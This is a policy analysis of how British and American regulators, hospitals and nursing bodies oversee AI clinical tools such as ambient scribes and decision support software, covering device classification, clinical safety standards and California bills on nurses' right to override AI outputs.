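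Clinicians have long experience of deciding which advice from colleagues and machines to accept. If an automatic cuff shows a dangerously low blood pressure in a patient who is sitting up and chatting, the nurse measures it again by hand. Nurses are also accountable for delegating tasks to healthcare assistants, and an AI tool could be seen as another assistant whose work needs checking. The comparison is imperfect because a nurse learns over months what an assistant is good at, whereas a supplier can change an AI tool overnight.

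A professional can also answer for the decision. A nurse who signs carelessly can lose their registration, which software doesn't have. Alternatives are still experimental. The American Academy of Nursing's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a position statement from February 2026, mentions a proposal for "digital boards" that would license and discipline AI systems, much as state boards do for clinicians. In a Utah pilot, a system called Doctronic can legally prescribe routine refills. Oregon, by contrast, passed a law in 2025 that stops AI agents from using nursing titles.

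Patients seem to want a person in charge when AI is used in their care. The National Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and found broad support for AI in healthcare, provided that certain conditions were met, including meaningful human oversight.

### Which scribes count as medical devices in Britain

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. On 29 July 2026 it published guidance on ambient scribes, the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. The MHRA judges that intention from the labelling, the instructions and the advertising, and the type of AI inside does not settle the matter. The guidance illustrates the rule with nine examples:

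| What the scribe does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes a consultation | No |
| Summarises it for the clinician to review before saving | No |
| Sorts it into structured lists, such as current medications, for the clinician to confirm | No |
| Suggests codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No |
| Drafts a letter or discharge summary from the conversation and the record | No |
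| Adds "generated insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Only summarises, but the maker claims that it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| Saves the notes and orders tests without any review | Yes |
| Suggests diagnoses from dictation and test results, with little or no reasoning shown | Yes |

A clinician reviews the output in all five of the "No" examples, but review alone does not keep a tool from being a device. The tool must also add nothing new that could affect the clinician's decision. A scribe may offer the code for asthma if the doctor said "asthma", but not if it inferred the diagnosis from talk of wheezing at night. An agent that calculated the new insulin dose of 24 units would therefore probably be a device, even if it left the order in the doctor's queue.

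One AI scribe can count as a medical device while an identical one does not, because their makers advertise them differently. The MHRA does not accept a disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" if the maker's website or sales presentation implies the opposite.

Devices are classed by risk. An outside body must certify products in Class IIa and above, but not those in Class I, the lowest class. A scribe belongs in Class IIa if it estimates how likely a patient is to have a disease so that clinicians can rely on the estimate when choosing treatment.

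On the same day, Rob Thompson, NHS England's chief digital officer, and Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, wrote jointly to NHS trusts and the regional boards that plan local services. Under NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), users remain responsible for "reviewing, validating and approving" anything a scribe produces before they rely on it for a patient's care. Boards must assure themselves that staff receive training, that someone is clearly accountable for decisions informed by the output, and that the organisation has considered automation bias.

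The letter also tells organisations to buy scribes that can connect to the patient record, whatever their regulatory status, and predicts that scribes will eventually order medicines and tests. A trust could therefore buy a scribe that is not a medical device and later receive an update that makes it one. The letter asks boards to have a process for reviewing such changes and to have contracts that let them manage these changes when the supplier updates the AI model.

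### The stricter position of 2025

A year earlier, NHS England had treated summarising as the point at which a scribe became a medical device. In *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, a law firm's summary of the April 2025 guidance, Analinkumar and McCarron took this to cover any output, other than a verbatim transcript, that professionals use for a medical purpose. According to SSLMCs, a group of local committees that represent GPs, NHS England's June 2025 warning set Class I status as the minimum for any scribe that summarises consultations. In October, the NHS's *Latest news* on digital regulation listed the same status as a requirement for suppliers joining a national registry of scribes.

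The law did not change between the two positions. National Health Executive's *MHRA and NHS England clarify rules for AI clinical scribes* notes that the new guidance only explains how to interpret existing law. But Analinkumar and McCarron pointed out that earlier MHRA guidance had classed software as a device if it summarised consultations and the summaries then went into the patient's record. So Brendan Delaney's view that summarising gives software a medical purpose was close to the official one when he gave it.

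The change removed more oversight after sale than before it. A Class I device never needed outside certification before sale, but makers of medical devices must monitor how their products perform and report serious incidents to the MHRA. Suppliers of scribes that are not devices have no such duty under device law.

Many suppliers may not have met the stricter rule anyway. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a preprint, identified 118 AI scribes on the UK market in November 2025, only nine of which explicitly claimed Class I status. Some of the others may have been registered without advertising it, but a hospital comparing products online could not have told which.

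### The American test

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. As the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 took some decision support software out of the legal definition of a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a note from a law firm, sets out the four criteria. To be exempt, software must meet all of them:

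1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing medical images, signals from laboratory-type tests, or patterns or signals from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information.
3. Its purpose is to support a healthcare professional, or give them recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

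Under the British guidance, a summarising scribe can stay exempt if a clinician reviews what it wrote. The fourth criterion is stricter, because an American decision support tool must also let the clinician see why it recommends something.

Suppose two programs advise the ward doctor to raise a patient's insulin dose from 20 to 24 units. One displays the three morning glucose results, the kidney tests and the guideline it applied, so the doctor can repeat the reasoning and notice, for example, that a kidney result is a week old. The other calculates the dose from hundreds of items in the record and displays only the answer. Because the doctor cannot review the basis for that answer before accepting or rejecting it, the second program fails the fourth criterion even if it meets the other three.

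Many deterioration predictions are also hard to check, because a list of the factors that raised the predicted risk may not be enough to judge whether the prediction is right.

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026. The statute did not change, and National Law Review's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* (2026) describes the guidance as non-binding. Covington reports that the FDA previously expected exempt software to offer a list of options. The FDA will now exercise "enforcement discretion" over software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. This means that it still regards the software as a device but chooses not to enforce the rules. The software must still meet the rest of the third criterion and all of the other three, and the FDA did not define when only one recommendation is appropriate.

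This concession has a drawback for anyone who relies on review, because a doctor who sees one option only has to agree with it instead of choosing among three. But the old rule was hard to defend when only one treatment was suitable, since adding two poor options wastes the doctor's attention and could even lead to a worse choice.

In 2022 the FDA held that software for time-critical decisions did not meet the third criterion. It now places this limit under the fourth, because a professional may have no chance to review the software's reasoning in an emergency. This is more logical, since a nurse responding to a collapsing patient cannot study the basis of an alert. The FDA has still not said when a decision becomes time-critical, so it is unclear whether a warning of sepsis hours ahead would count.

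In the revision, the FDA also wants software to put the details that matter for the decision first, avoid overloading the reviewer, and base its recommendations on "well-understood and accepted sources" such as clinical guidelines. The agency might not regulate some documentation tools, such as software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a diagnostic recommendation, provided that a clinician stays involved and the software does not analyse the image itself.

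The FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", but Covington does not see it as a fundamental deregulatory shift. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) likewise calls the updates incremental. According to Covington, the guidance does not address AI directly, so it is unclear how a chatbot for clinicians could meet the criteria.

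### What nursing bodies ask of the nurse

Nursing organisations broadly accept that the nurse should keep the final judgement. According to the American Academy of Nursing, the American Nurses Association (ANA) holds that AI must assist, and never replace, a nurse's judgement and compassion. The ANA's code of ethics asks nurses to stay informed about technologies and to acknowledge their benefits and harms.

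In the UK, the Nursing and Midwifery Council's Code requires nurses to keep clear and accurate records and to put their name to the entries they make. A nurse who signs an AI scribe's draft therefore has the same duty as for a note they typed. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires staff to check the notes every time they use a scribe, soon enough for the review to be meaningful, and to correct any mistakes before the text enters the record. If the scribe has translated a conversation, someone who understands the language may need to check it too. Staff may also decide not to use a scribe, for example in a highly sensitive conversation.

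The American Academy of Nursing, a health policy organisation, wants every hospital's AI policies to require human oversight. Yet its statement gives reasons to doubt that nurses can provide this oversight unaided. Nurses may not understand the algorithm or the data behind it, a tool's accuracy can decline over time, and mistakes can be hard to discover. Documentation tools and alerts can also add to nurses' mental load and give them extra work that nobody counts.

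For this reason, the Academy asks for measures that an individual nurse cannot arrange. It wants developers and hospitals to disclose when AI is in use, the tool's known limitations and how its performance has changed. It also calls for lasting funding for AI training, and for nurses to take part in buying and monitoring the tools.

In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, Hagland (2026) interviewed Goettl, the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, which includes the ANA. Goettl was concerned that companies develop clinical tools without nurses and then hand them to nurses to use. On children's wards, for example, an AI scribe has to work out which voice is the patient's and which belong to the family. He also said that nurses do not always explain aloud what they are doing, and would have to learn to do so for a scribe to record it. Until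 they do, a nurse reviewing the draft must look for care that the draft omits as well as errors in it, and omissions are harder to notice.

### When the review is weak

If a tool is exempt because a clinician will review its output, a poor review removes the main protection against its mistakes. The exemption depends on what the maker intends, and device law does not require the maker of an exempt scribe to measure how many errors reviewers catch. A supplier can design a scribe for careful review and sell it to a clinic where nobody has time for that.

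The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects that responsibility for an AI scribe's errors will now fall more heavily on individual clinicians and trusts. The college, a professional body for hospital doctors, argues that summarising is more than clerical work because the software selects what is important enough to include. It does not oppose AI as such, and wants scribes to connect to patient records and eventually help to order tests. But it fears that harm from loosely regulated tools would damage confidence and lead to tighter restrictions later.

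The college is right that summarising involves judgement. If a patient mentions a fall in passing and the scribe leaves it out, the next nurse may not think to assess the patient's risk of falling. The MHRA answers that the clinician who heard about the fall will add it to the summary. This works if the clinician remembers the fall and reads the summary closely.

Some errors are hard to detect even for a careful reader. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* describes experts' concern about "lossy compression", in which the tool discards sound it treats as nonessential before it transcribes the recording. A word lost at that stage would be missing from both the transcript and the summary, so comparing them would not reveal the gap.

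NHS England's advice to staff also allows organisations to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed the summary, unless they need them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Deletion protects patients' privacy and saves storage, but afterwards nobody can compare the note with what the patient said. An organisation that wants to know how well its staff review scribes' drafts would have to keep at least a sample of the recordings for a while.

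Under the MHRA's guidance, manufacturers should reduce risks first through design and then through other protective measures, because warnings are the weakest kind of control. This counts against relying heavily on clinician review, since an instruction to "check before saving" is close to a warning. An AI scribe that cannot save a summary until someone confirms it has a stronger control, though the confirmation does not prove that the person read the summary.

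### The regulators' reply

Tallon told National Health Executive that the guidance would "unlock faster uptake of lower risk tools" and give clinicians more time with patients, while protections would still apply to products that support diagnosis or treatment. There is a good case for such proportionate rules, because a regulator has limited staff and reviewing transcription tools leaves them less time for software that recommends drug doses. Suppliers benefit too, and techUK, the technology industry's trade body, welcomes the clarity in its statement *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026).

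However, a summarising scribe counts as low-risk partly because a clinician reads the summary. Using that rating to justify relying on clinician review is circular unless separate evidence shows that clinicians catch the errors. The argument for relying on review is stronger for plain transcription, where the tool has fewer chances to leave things out.

The National Commission's proposals would fill only part of the gap. In September 2026 it recommended that new AI models start under close supervision and that AI-enabled medical devices be monitored for as long as they are in use. That monitoring would not cover an AI scribe unless it counted as a medical device. The government had not formally responded when the Commission published its recommendations.

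The regulators also point out that organisations keep their duties whether or not a tool is a medical device. NHS clinical safety standards, including the requirement for a safety case, apply to every digital product the NHS uses. These duties provide a second safeguard in a large hospital with specialist staff, but they are less dependable in a small GP practice. SSLMCs considered it unrealistic for every practice to appoint its own clinical safety officer, the clinician responsible for a system's safety case. It also found that many of the regional boards practices might turn to could not yet provide consistent help.

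## The view that the organisation must approve and monitor each tool

A nurse who reviews an AI scribe's draft can correct the note on the screen but cannot tell how often the tool gets notes wrong. A second view is therefore that the hospital should be the main safeguard, by testing each tool before staff use it, deciding what they may use it for, and continuing to measure its performance. England has had formal standards for this work since 2009, while American hospitals have newer, voluntary arrangements.

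### What one nurse cannot see

Suppose an AI scribe leaves out an allergy in one of every 200 nursing assessments where the patient mentions one. A nurse who admits one such patient a week will come across the error about once in four years, and will probably take it for a one-off. In a hospital with 200 such nurses, the error happens about once a week. Staff who compared 500 recordings of these assessments with the signed notes would probably find two or three cases.

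Faults in ordinary software have stayed hidden for years in much the same way. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues list several in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*. One version of QRISK2, a calculator that GPs use to estimate the risk of heart disease and stroke, produced wrong results between 2009 and 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people. A fault in the national breast screening system lasted from 2009 to 2018 and affected 122,000 women.

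These cases support monitoring by organisations, because a GP looking at one plausible score had no reason to doubt it. The cases also show that organisations can miss a fault for seven or nine years when nobody examines the data they hold.

The hospital also has powers that the nurse lacks. It can demand the supplier's test results, limit the tool's permissions, refuse an update or switch the tool off. It can assess several tools together, which matters when one tool weakens a check that another relies on, as the glucose sensor did in the insulin example.

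If an AI scribe falls outside medical device law, the hospital may be the only body other than the supplier to assess it before use. According to HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026), the MHRA advises users of these products to "carefully consider" what they need for safe deployment.

### The English procedure

England divides the work between two standards named after the Data Coordination Board, the body that issued them. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys it. For a new scribe, the procedure runs as follows:

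1. The manufacturer assesses the product. It appoints a clinical safety officer and keeps a hazard log, which is the running list of ways the system could harm patients, each with its risk rating and controls. It then writes a clinical safety case, which it can give to every customer.
2. The hospital asks for the manufacturer's safety case before buying and checks that it covers the intended use.
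3. The hospital assesses its own use under DCB0160. Its own clinical safety officer, a registered professional with training in digital safety, leads this work and produces a separate hazard log and safety case.
4. The clinical safety officer decides whether the remaining risks are acceptable and gives clinical sign-off. Senior managers have overall accountability for the decision to go live.
5. Staff monitor the scribe in use, report incidents and add new hazards to the log.
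6. The hospital reassesses the scribe when the supplier updates it or a ward wants to use it differently, and again when the hospital withdraws it. The manufacturer must also revisit its own safety case after changes and reported incidents.

The hospital has to do its own assessment because the same product carries different risks in different places. An AI scribe that works well in a quiet clinic may miss much of what a breathless patient says on an admissions ward. The manufacturer cannot know how noisy the ward is, whether agency nurses have been trained to use the tool, or which other systems will receive its notes.

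NHS England has additional requirements for AI scribes. The hospital should collect and analyse its monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, for example through regular audits of notes. A pilot may last up to four months, and the supplier must still comply during it. The time limit stops a hospital from calling a tool a pilot indefinitely.

NHS England also runs a registry of scribe suppliers, where hospitals can find each supplier's evidence. The suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. The registry is meant to make a hospital's own assessment easier, and a hospital that treats a listing as approval has skipped that assessment.

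### A missed allergy in the hazard log

NHS England planned to publish example hazard logs for scribes during 2026 and 2027. The entry below is invented and covers a scribe that nurses use when they admit patients.

A hazard's risk rating combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. The matrix in the safety case for the NHS's *Core Information Standard* gives a score from 1 to 5:

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
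|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Scores of 4 and 5 are unacceptable, and the organisation must reduce the risk. A score of 3 is undesirable, and is acceptable only when reducing the risk further is impractical. A score of 2 is tolerable if reducing the risk further would cost more than it is worth, and a score of 1 needs no further action.

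In the example, a patient tells the admitting nurse that penicillin once made her throat swell. The scribe's draft leaves this out and the nurse signs it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The signed nursing assessment omits an allergy that the patient reported. |
| Causes | The microphone misses quiet speech, or the software drops the remark when it summarises. The nurse does not notice the gap. |
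| Effect | A doctor relies on the record and prescribes penicillin. The prescribing software has no allergy to warn about. The patient has a severe reaction and may die. |
| First rating | Medium likelihood, major consequence: 3 |
| Controls | The scribe cannot fill in the allergy field. The nurse must ask the patient and complete it before signing. The screen shows allergies already in the record. Nurses learn to repeat each allergy aloud. Staff compare a monthly sample of recordings with signed notes. |
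| Remaining risk | Very low likelihood, major consequence: 2 |

The consequence is "major" because the matrix uses that category for the death of one patient. The likelihood of harm is "medium", which means that it is possible. For an omission to cause harm, somebody must also prescribe the wrong drug, and the pharmacist and the nurse giving it must both fail to discover the allergy. "High" would be too pessimistic because it means that staff reasonably expect the harm in most cases.

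The charity Patient Safety Learning warns that failing to record an allergy can put a patient at immediate risk. Someone who later reads the record can't tell whether the patient has no allergy or has one that wasn't recorded.

None of the controls makes a severe reaction less dangerous, so the consequence stays at "major" and only the likelihood falls. If the hospital relied on training and a reminder to check the draft, it might argue that the likelihood had dropped from medium to low, but the matrix gives a score of 3 for both. The hospital could accept that score only if no further control was practical, and reserving the allergy field for the nurse is usually practical.

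The clinical safety officer then needs evidence for "very low". Suppose staff test the scribe and its controls on 300 admissions where the patient reported an allergy, and every allergy reaches the signed record. That is encouraging, but if the true failure rate were 1%, a test of 300 would still show no failures about one time in 20. With 1,000 such patients a year, a 1% rate would mean ten missing allergies. Most would cause no harm, but the test alone cannot rule out a failure rate this high, so the controls should include the monthly comparison.

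How the hospital describes the hazard also affects the risk rating and the controls. If the supplier releases an update that makes the scribe miss more allergies on every ward, several patients could die before anyone notices. This is "catastrophic" on the matrix and scores 4 even at low likelihood, so the hospital would have to act. A separate entry for updates would lead to different controls, such as testing each new version on stored recordings before use and keeping a way to return to the old one. A hospital that logged only the single missed allergy could approve the scribe without considering the risk of a faulty update.

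### Whether the standards have changed

The current versions of both standards date from 2018, before today's AI scribes existed. NHS England held a public consultation on them, *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, from 29 June to 11 September 2026. It will publish a summary of the responses before it revises the standards, so hospitals must still use the 2018 text.

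Eleven focus groups met between January and July 2025 to prepare for the consultation. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, they wanted to keep mandatory standards and found no existing alternative. They also found large gaps in the standards, including in their coverage of AI, interactions between complex systems, and monitoring after a tool goes live. NHS England accepts that the standards do not adequately address the risks of AI and ambient voice technology.

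Lack of monitoring is the most serious of these gaps for AI tools. A conventional electronic drug chart generally works as it did when the hospital approved it, until somebody changes the software. An AI scribe's performance can also drop because the patients have changed, for instance when a ward starts to admit more people whose accents the model handles badly.

Yvette Khozam, chief pharmacy information officer at two NHS trusts in Essex, has a similar worry about the data security rules. Khozam objects in *We can fix the hidden flaws in ambient voice technology* that the NHS is expanding AI scribing under assurance models based on standards set in 2016.

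The standards may also gain more legal force. At present NHS bodies must "have regard to" them, meaning they must take them into account and need a good reason to depart from them. Since July 2025, the law has allowed new information standards to impose a duty to comply, and since February 2026 it has allowed that duty to extend to IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers in future versions of the standards.

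### Certification in the United States, guidance in Ireland

The United States has no standard like DCB0160 that requires a safety case for each tool in each hospital. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, issued voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems and technology companies. The guidance covers many of the same topics as the English standards. It recommends that hospitals set up formal governance for AI, assess risks and bias, train staff, monitor the tools in use and report safety events confidentially.

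The two organisations followed this with governance playbooks in May 2026 and a voluntary certification in June. The certification covers a health organisation's governance of AI, not the products it uses. A nurse at a certified hospital therefore cannot infer that the AI scribe on the ward is accurate, only that the hospital has a process that should reveal whether it is.

An assessor who examines the whole process can ask how the hospital finds out which AI tools it has, including functions that arrive in updates. A separate safety case for each tool would miss any that the hospital has overlooked. However, a process that looks good on paper may not be in use on every ward. Certification is also voluntary, so the hospitals that seek it may be those that already govern AI well.

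In Ireland, the Health Information and Quality Authority (HIQA), which sets standards for health and social care and inspects services, has worked on national guidance for the safe and responsible use of AI. Small services could use national guidance instead of writing their own policy, but they would still need to find out whether a particular tool works with their patients.

### Where nurses sit

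In England, a nurse with the required training can serve as a clinical safety officer, who reviews a tool's risks and gives or withholds clinical sign-off. The officer must be a registered health or care professional. In its consultation, NHS England asked whether experienced people without professional registration should also be eligible. That could ease shortages, but it might also mean fewer officers who have worked on a ward.

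Many trusts also have a chief nursing information officer, a senior nurse who works on digital systems. NHS England addressed its July 2026 letter on scribes to these officers, their medical and technical counterparts, and chief executives. The role gives nursing a say in buying and introducing a tool, but its holder cannot give the clinical safety officer's sign-off unless they also hold that post.

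Ward nurses who join an AI committee usually advise, and the committee or an executive decides. The nurses' knowledge is most useful when the committee is choosing controls. In the allergy example, a software engineer may assume that the nurse reviews the draft at the bedside. A nurse from the admissions ward may know that staff sign their notes at the end of a shift, after admitting five patients, and cannot remember who mentioned penicillin. The committee would then change the likelihood in the hazard log and have reason to choose a control that works during the nurse's conversation with the patient.

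Nurses can also help decide which uses the hospital permits and what result should lead it to suspend a tool. If they join only after the hospital has signed the contract, they can no longer influence most of those decisions, and their job becomes training colleagues to work with the product as it is.

A clinical safety officer needs some independence too. Oskrochi and colleagues, some of whom work in this field, note that officers often have to challenge senior people during a purchase. They describe the usual training as nine to 12 hours, much of it online and self-directed. A nurse who has just completed this training and has no protected time for the role will find it hard to tell a chief executive that a popular tool is not ready.

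### Three in four tools without full evidence

The view assumes that organisations make these assessments. The best test of that assumption in England is the study by Oskrochi and colleagues, the source of the claim that about three in four digital tools in a typical NHS trust lack evidence of compliance.

In early 2025 the researchers sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations, covering all trusts and regional boards. They asked how many digital health tools each used and how many of those tools had safety cases under DCB0129 and DCB0160. By June, 204 had replied, and 147 gave enough data to calculate a compliance rate.

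Among the 111 hospital, mental health and community trusts in that group, the median trust had both safety cases for 24.5% of its tools. A quarter of the trusts had both for about 8% of their tools or less, and another quarter had both for at least half. The "three in four" figure is the share of the median trust's tools that lacked one or both safety cases.

When all the tools are pooled, only 17.3% had both safety cases and about 70% had neither. The 17.3% is about half the average rate per organisation, which suggests that organisations with many tools had assessed a smaller share of them. Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* quoted Ben Jeeves, chair of a council of clinical safety officers, as calling the findings "alarming" but not surprising.

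The headline figure of more than 10,000 tools without any documented assurance is an estimate. The researchers counted 5,982 such tools among the 8,536 for which they had full answers, and extrapolated to the 14,747 that organisations reported using. They counted installations, so a product in use at 50 trusts counts as 50 tools. This is reasonable for DCB0160, which requires each organisation to do its own assessment.

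The trusts did not agree on what to count. Some reported three digital tools, one reported 1,115, and one organisation thought only its "five core EPR systems" (electronic patient records) were covered. A trust that counts only its main systems probably leaves out the tools it is least likely to have assessed, so the real compliance rate could be lower than reported.

Some of the missing paperwork concerns old software that has run for years without known problems. In October 2024 the clinical safety officers' council argued that the risk from such systems was likely to be lower. Oskrochi and colleagues reject this and point to faults like the one in QRISK2. Long use is good evidence against obvious faults, such as a system that crashes or prints the wrong name, but much weaker evidence against the hidden errors that monitoring is meant to find.

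The study did not separate AI tools from other software or cover GP practices. AI scribes are new, so trusts have less excuse for lacking a safety case and may have one more often for scribes than for old laboratory systems. The researchers did not examine the quality of the safety cases or measure harm to patients. At least two of the researchers have commercial interests in clinical safety services, which gives them a reason to stress the problem, though the figures come from the trusts' own replies.

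Some trusts explained their low rates. One did not request the manufacturer's safety case when it bought software. Another began clinical safety work only in 2022 and applied it to new systems and upgrades. A third reviewed older systems after a serious incident or when they were being developed further. No national body collects compliance figures. Oskrochi and colleagues call the standards a legal requirement, but the duty to "have regard" to them is weaker than that. The focus groups also found the current means of enforcement insufficient.

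Full compliance is possible, at least for an organisation with a moderate number of tools. Thirteen organisations reported it for every tool they used, and the largest inventory among the fully compliant trusts was 50 tools. The low rates therefore seem to result more from failures of priority and staffing than from standards that are impossible to meet. It is less clear whether a trust with 1,000 tools could do the same without many more clinical safety officers.

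Bird & Bird's *AI Scribes in the NHS* (2026) reports that on 6 August 2026 the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, an independent national investigator, announced a formal investigation into the use of ambient voice technology in NHS hospitals. The investigation may provide more specific evidence on scribes.

### Slow committees and thick files

Many clinicians would object that approval by committee is slow and adds paperwork without making care safer. Under DCB0160, 100 trusts that buy the same scribe must write 100 safety cases. NHS SCW (2023), a support unit for NHS organisations in southern England, describes the process as "siloed and repetitive". If the tool is good, delay keeps its benefits from patients, and staff who wait months for an approved scribe may turn to an unapproved one on their phones.

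The usual reply is that organisations should share the work. NHS SCW proposes assessing a tool once for a group of organisations that will use it for a similar purpose, from two GP practices up to the whole country. Oskrochi and colleagues want a central, preferably public, database of manufacturers' safety cases, and a way for trusts to share their own assessments and warn one another about incidents. If one hospital discovered that the latest version of an AI scribe left allergies out of its notes, other hospitals could learn of the fault from its warning instead of having to find it themselves.

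Some parts of an assessment are better suited to sharing than others. Organisations can test once, with a suitable range of voices, how well the scribe picks up quiet speech, but they have to check on each ward whether nurses sign their notes at the bedside. Oskrochi and colleagues warn about organisations copying safety cases from elsewhere without adapting them, and a badly run shared scheme would lead to more of this.

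A hospital can also match the effort to the risk. The focus groups widely supported risk tiers like those for medical devices, with fewer requirements for low-risk products. A tool that rewrites a staff newsletter needs less scrutiny than one that suggests insulin doses. Not every hospital needs a new committee. The procedure at RDaSH, an NHS trust in Yorkshire and Lincolnshire, uses the trust's existing risk management arrangements wherever practical and includes clinical decision support in its safety cases.

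Frequent updates are harder to deal with. NHS England notes that suppliers have moved from large, occasional releases to small changes in short cycles. A committee that meets every two months cannot review each change. The hospital could decide in advance which changes need a full reassessment, such as a new function or a new group of patients. For the rest, it could run the updated scribe on a fixed set of recordings and compare the results with the previous version's. A small team could do this between meetings.

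The complaint about paperwork is the stronger half of the objection. North East London's camera system had a safety case, yet the trust's later review did not support keeping it in bedrooms. The standards provide no way to audit the quality of a safety case, so a hospital that only fills in a template can look as compliant as one that has tested the tool.

The hospital can address this by tying the hazard log to what happens on the ward rather than by adding paperwork. For the missed allergy, a named person could compare 100 recorded admissions with the signed notes each month. The committee could also decide before go-live that a single omitted allergy will suspend the scribe on admissions until the clinical safety officer has found the cause, so that nobody on the ward would need to wait for the next committee meeting.

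## The view that nurses need an enforceable right to override

A third view is that nurses need a legal right to override an AI tool (to decide against following its output) and a way to enforce that right against their employer. The hospital that approves and monitors the tool also employs the nurses, so nurses who think the tool is wrong about a patient may hesitate to override it if their managers want them to use it.

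The main advocates are National Nurses United, an American union of more than 225,000 registered nurses, and its Californian affiliate, the California Nurses Association. In 2026 the association sponsored two bills on AI, and the California legislature passed both at the end of August. On 30 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to preserve clinicians' independent judgement. The same day he vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected nurses who overrode the software based on their own judgement.

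### The unions' case

Clinician review is a safeguard only if the reviewer can reject an AI tool's output without risking retaliation. Liz Ortega, the Assembly member who wrote AB 2575, told Capitol Weekly that health workers were in a "double bind". She said their bosses expected them to follow the output, but they were blamed if they followed a wrong one and risked retaliation if they overrode it.

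Hospital records can add to the pressure on nurses to follow the software. If a nurse wrongly ignores a true alert, the log shows the time of the alert and who dismissed it, but after a nurse rightly ignores a false one, the patient stays well and there is no incident to prove the nurse right. A nurse who wants to stay out of trouble will therefore tend to follow the software in doubtful cases, and a policy giving nurses the final judgement does little to change that.

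The unions also argue that employers have a financial motive. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, Sandy Reding, the president of the California Nurses Association, said that corporations want machines to overrule nurses and want nurses to keep quiet about it. Mia Bonta, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1979, warned against relying exclusively on AI to do things "quicker and cheaper". This motive can matter even if managers mean no harm, because a hospital that bought a tool to save nursing time loses some of the saving whenever a nurse stops to question it.

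Time is another obstacle. To disagree properly, a nurse may have to examine the patient, look up the data behind the recommendation, phone a doctor and write down the reasons.

This account of incentives is plausible, but it does not show how often employers punish nurses for overriding. Ortega was repeating what workers had told her. The unions also want to protect jobs. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Federation of Labor Unions, said in the same press release that AB 2575 would ensure AI tools "do not replace our jobs". The bill that passed set no limits on layoffs or staffing, so the case for it depends on whether it would have made care safer.

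### What survived of the two bills

Legislators amended both bills heavily, and some of the best-known protections disappeared before the final vote.

| Protection | Bill | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff receive information about each tool | AB 2575 | Legislators weakened it in June and later removed it |
| Staff receive notice that they may override | AB 2575 | Legislators removed it in June |
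| Employers may not retaliate for an override | AB 2575 | Passed, then vetoed |
| Developers and hospitals may not escape liability by blaming a worker's failure to override | AB 2575 | Passed, then vetoed |
| No clinical decision is based solely on an AI output | AB 1979 | Legislators removed it by July |
| Clinicians keep the ability to use independent judgement | AB 1979 | Law from 1 January 2027 |
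| AI may not independently do work that requires a licence | AB 1979 | Law from 1 January 2027 |

California Assembly's *AB 2575* (2026), an analysis of the April version, describes a duty to inform everyone who used a decision support tool or saw its outputs. That information included a notice that workers could override an output when that was appropriate for the patient and within their scope of practice. By June, the amended text in California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) would have required a hospital to keep a list of its tools and to explain a tool's intended use, known risks and validation only if staff asked. The final version had no disclosure section.

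That loss matters because a nurse who does not know a tool's limits has less reason to doubt it. Another new law, SB 503, partly makes up for it. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) explains that the law requires developers to give hospitals a statement of each tool's intended uses and foreseeable risks, with documentation on its training data and performance. A ward nurse will still depend on the hospital to pass this information on.

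The main provision of AB 2575 was a ban on retaliation. GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) reproduces the final text from the official record. Under that text, an employer could not have punished a direct patient care worker "based solely on" the worker's override of, or reliance on, an AI output. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care, stay within their scope of practice and follow the employer's written policies. Policies requiring them to accept the software's output would not have counted, so a hospital could not have ordered nurses to obey an alert and then disciplined them for overriding it.

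A worker could have complained to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law. The commissioner could have ordered temporary relief, issued a citation or taken the employer to court. But the word "solely" would have weakened the protection. An employer who wanted to punish an override could have looked for a second reason, such as late notes, which most nurses on a busy ward have.

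The liability clause concerned a legal defence called superseding cause, in which a defendant argues that a later event broke the link between its fault and the harm. The bill would have stopped anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed a decision support tool from arguing that a worker's failure to override it was such an event. Those defendants could still have argued that the worker shared the fault, or shown that they had taken reasonable precautions. The clause would not have applied to malpractice claims against individual licensed clinicians.

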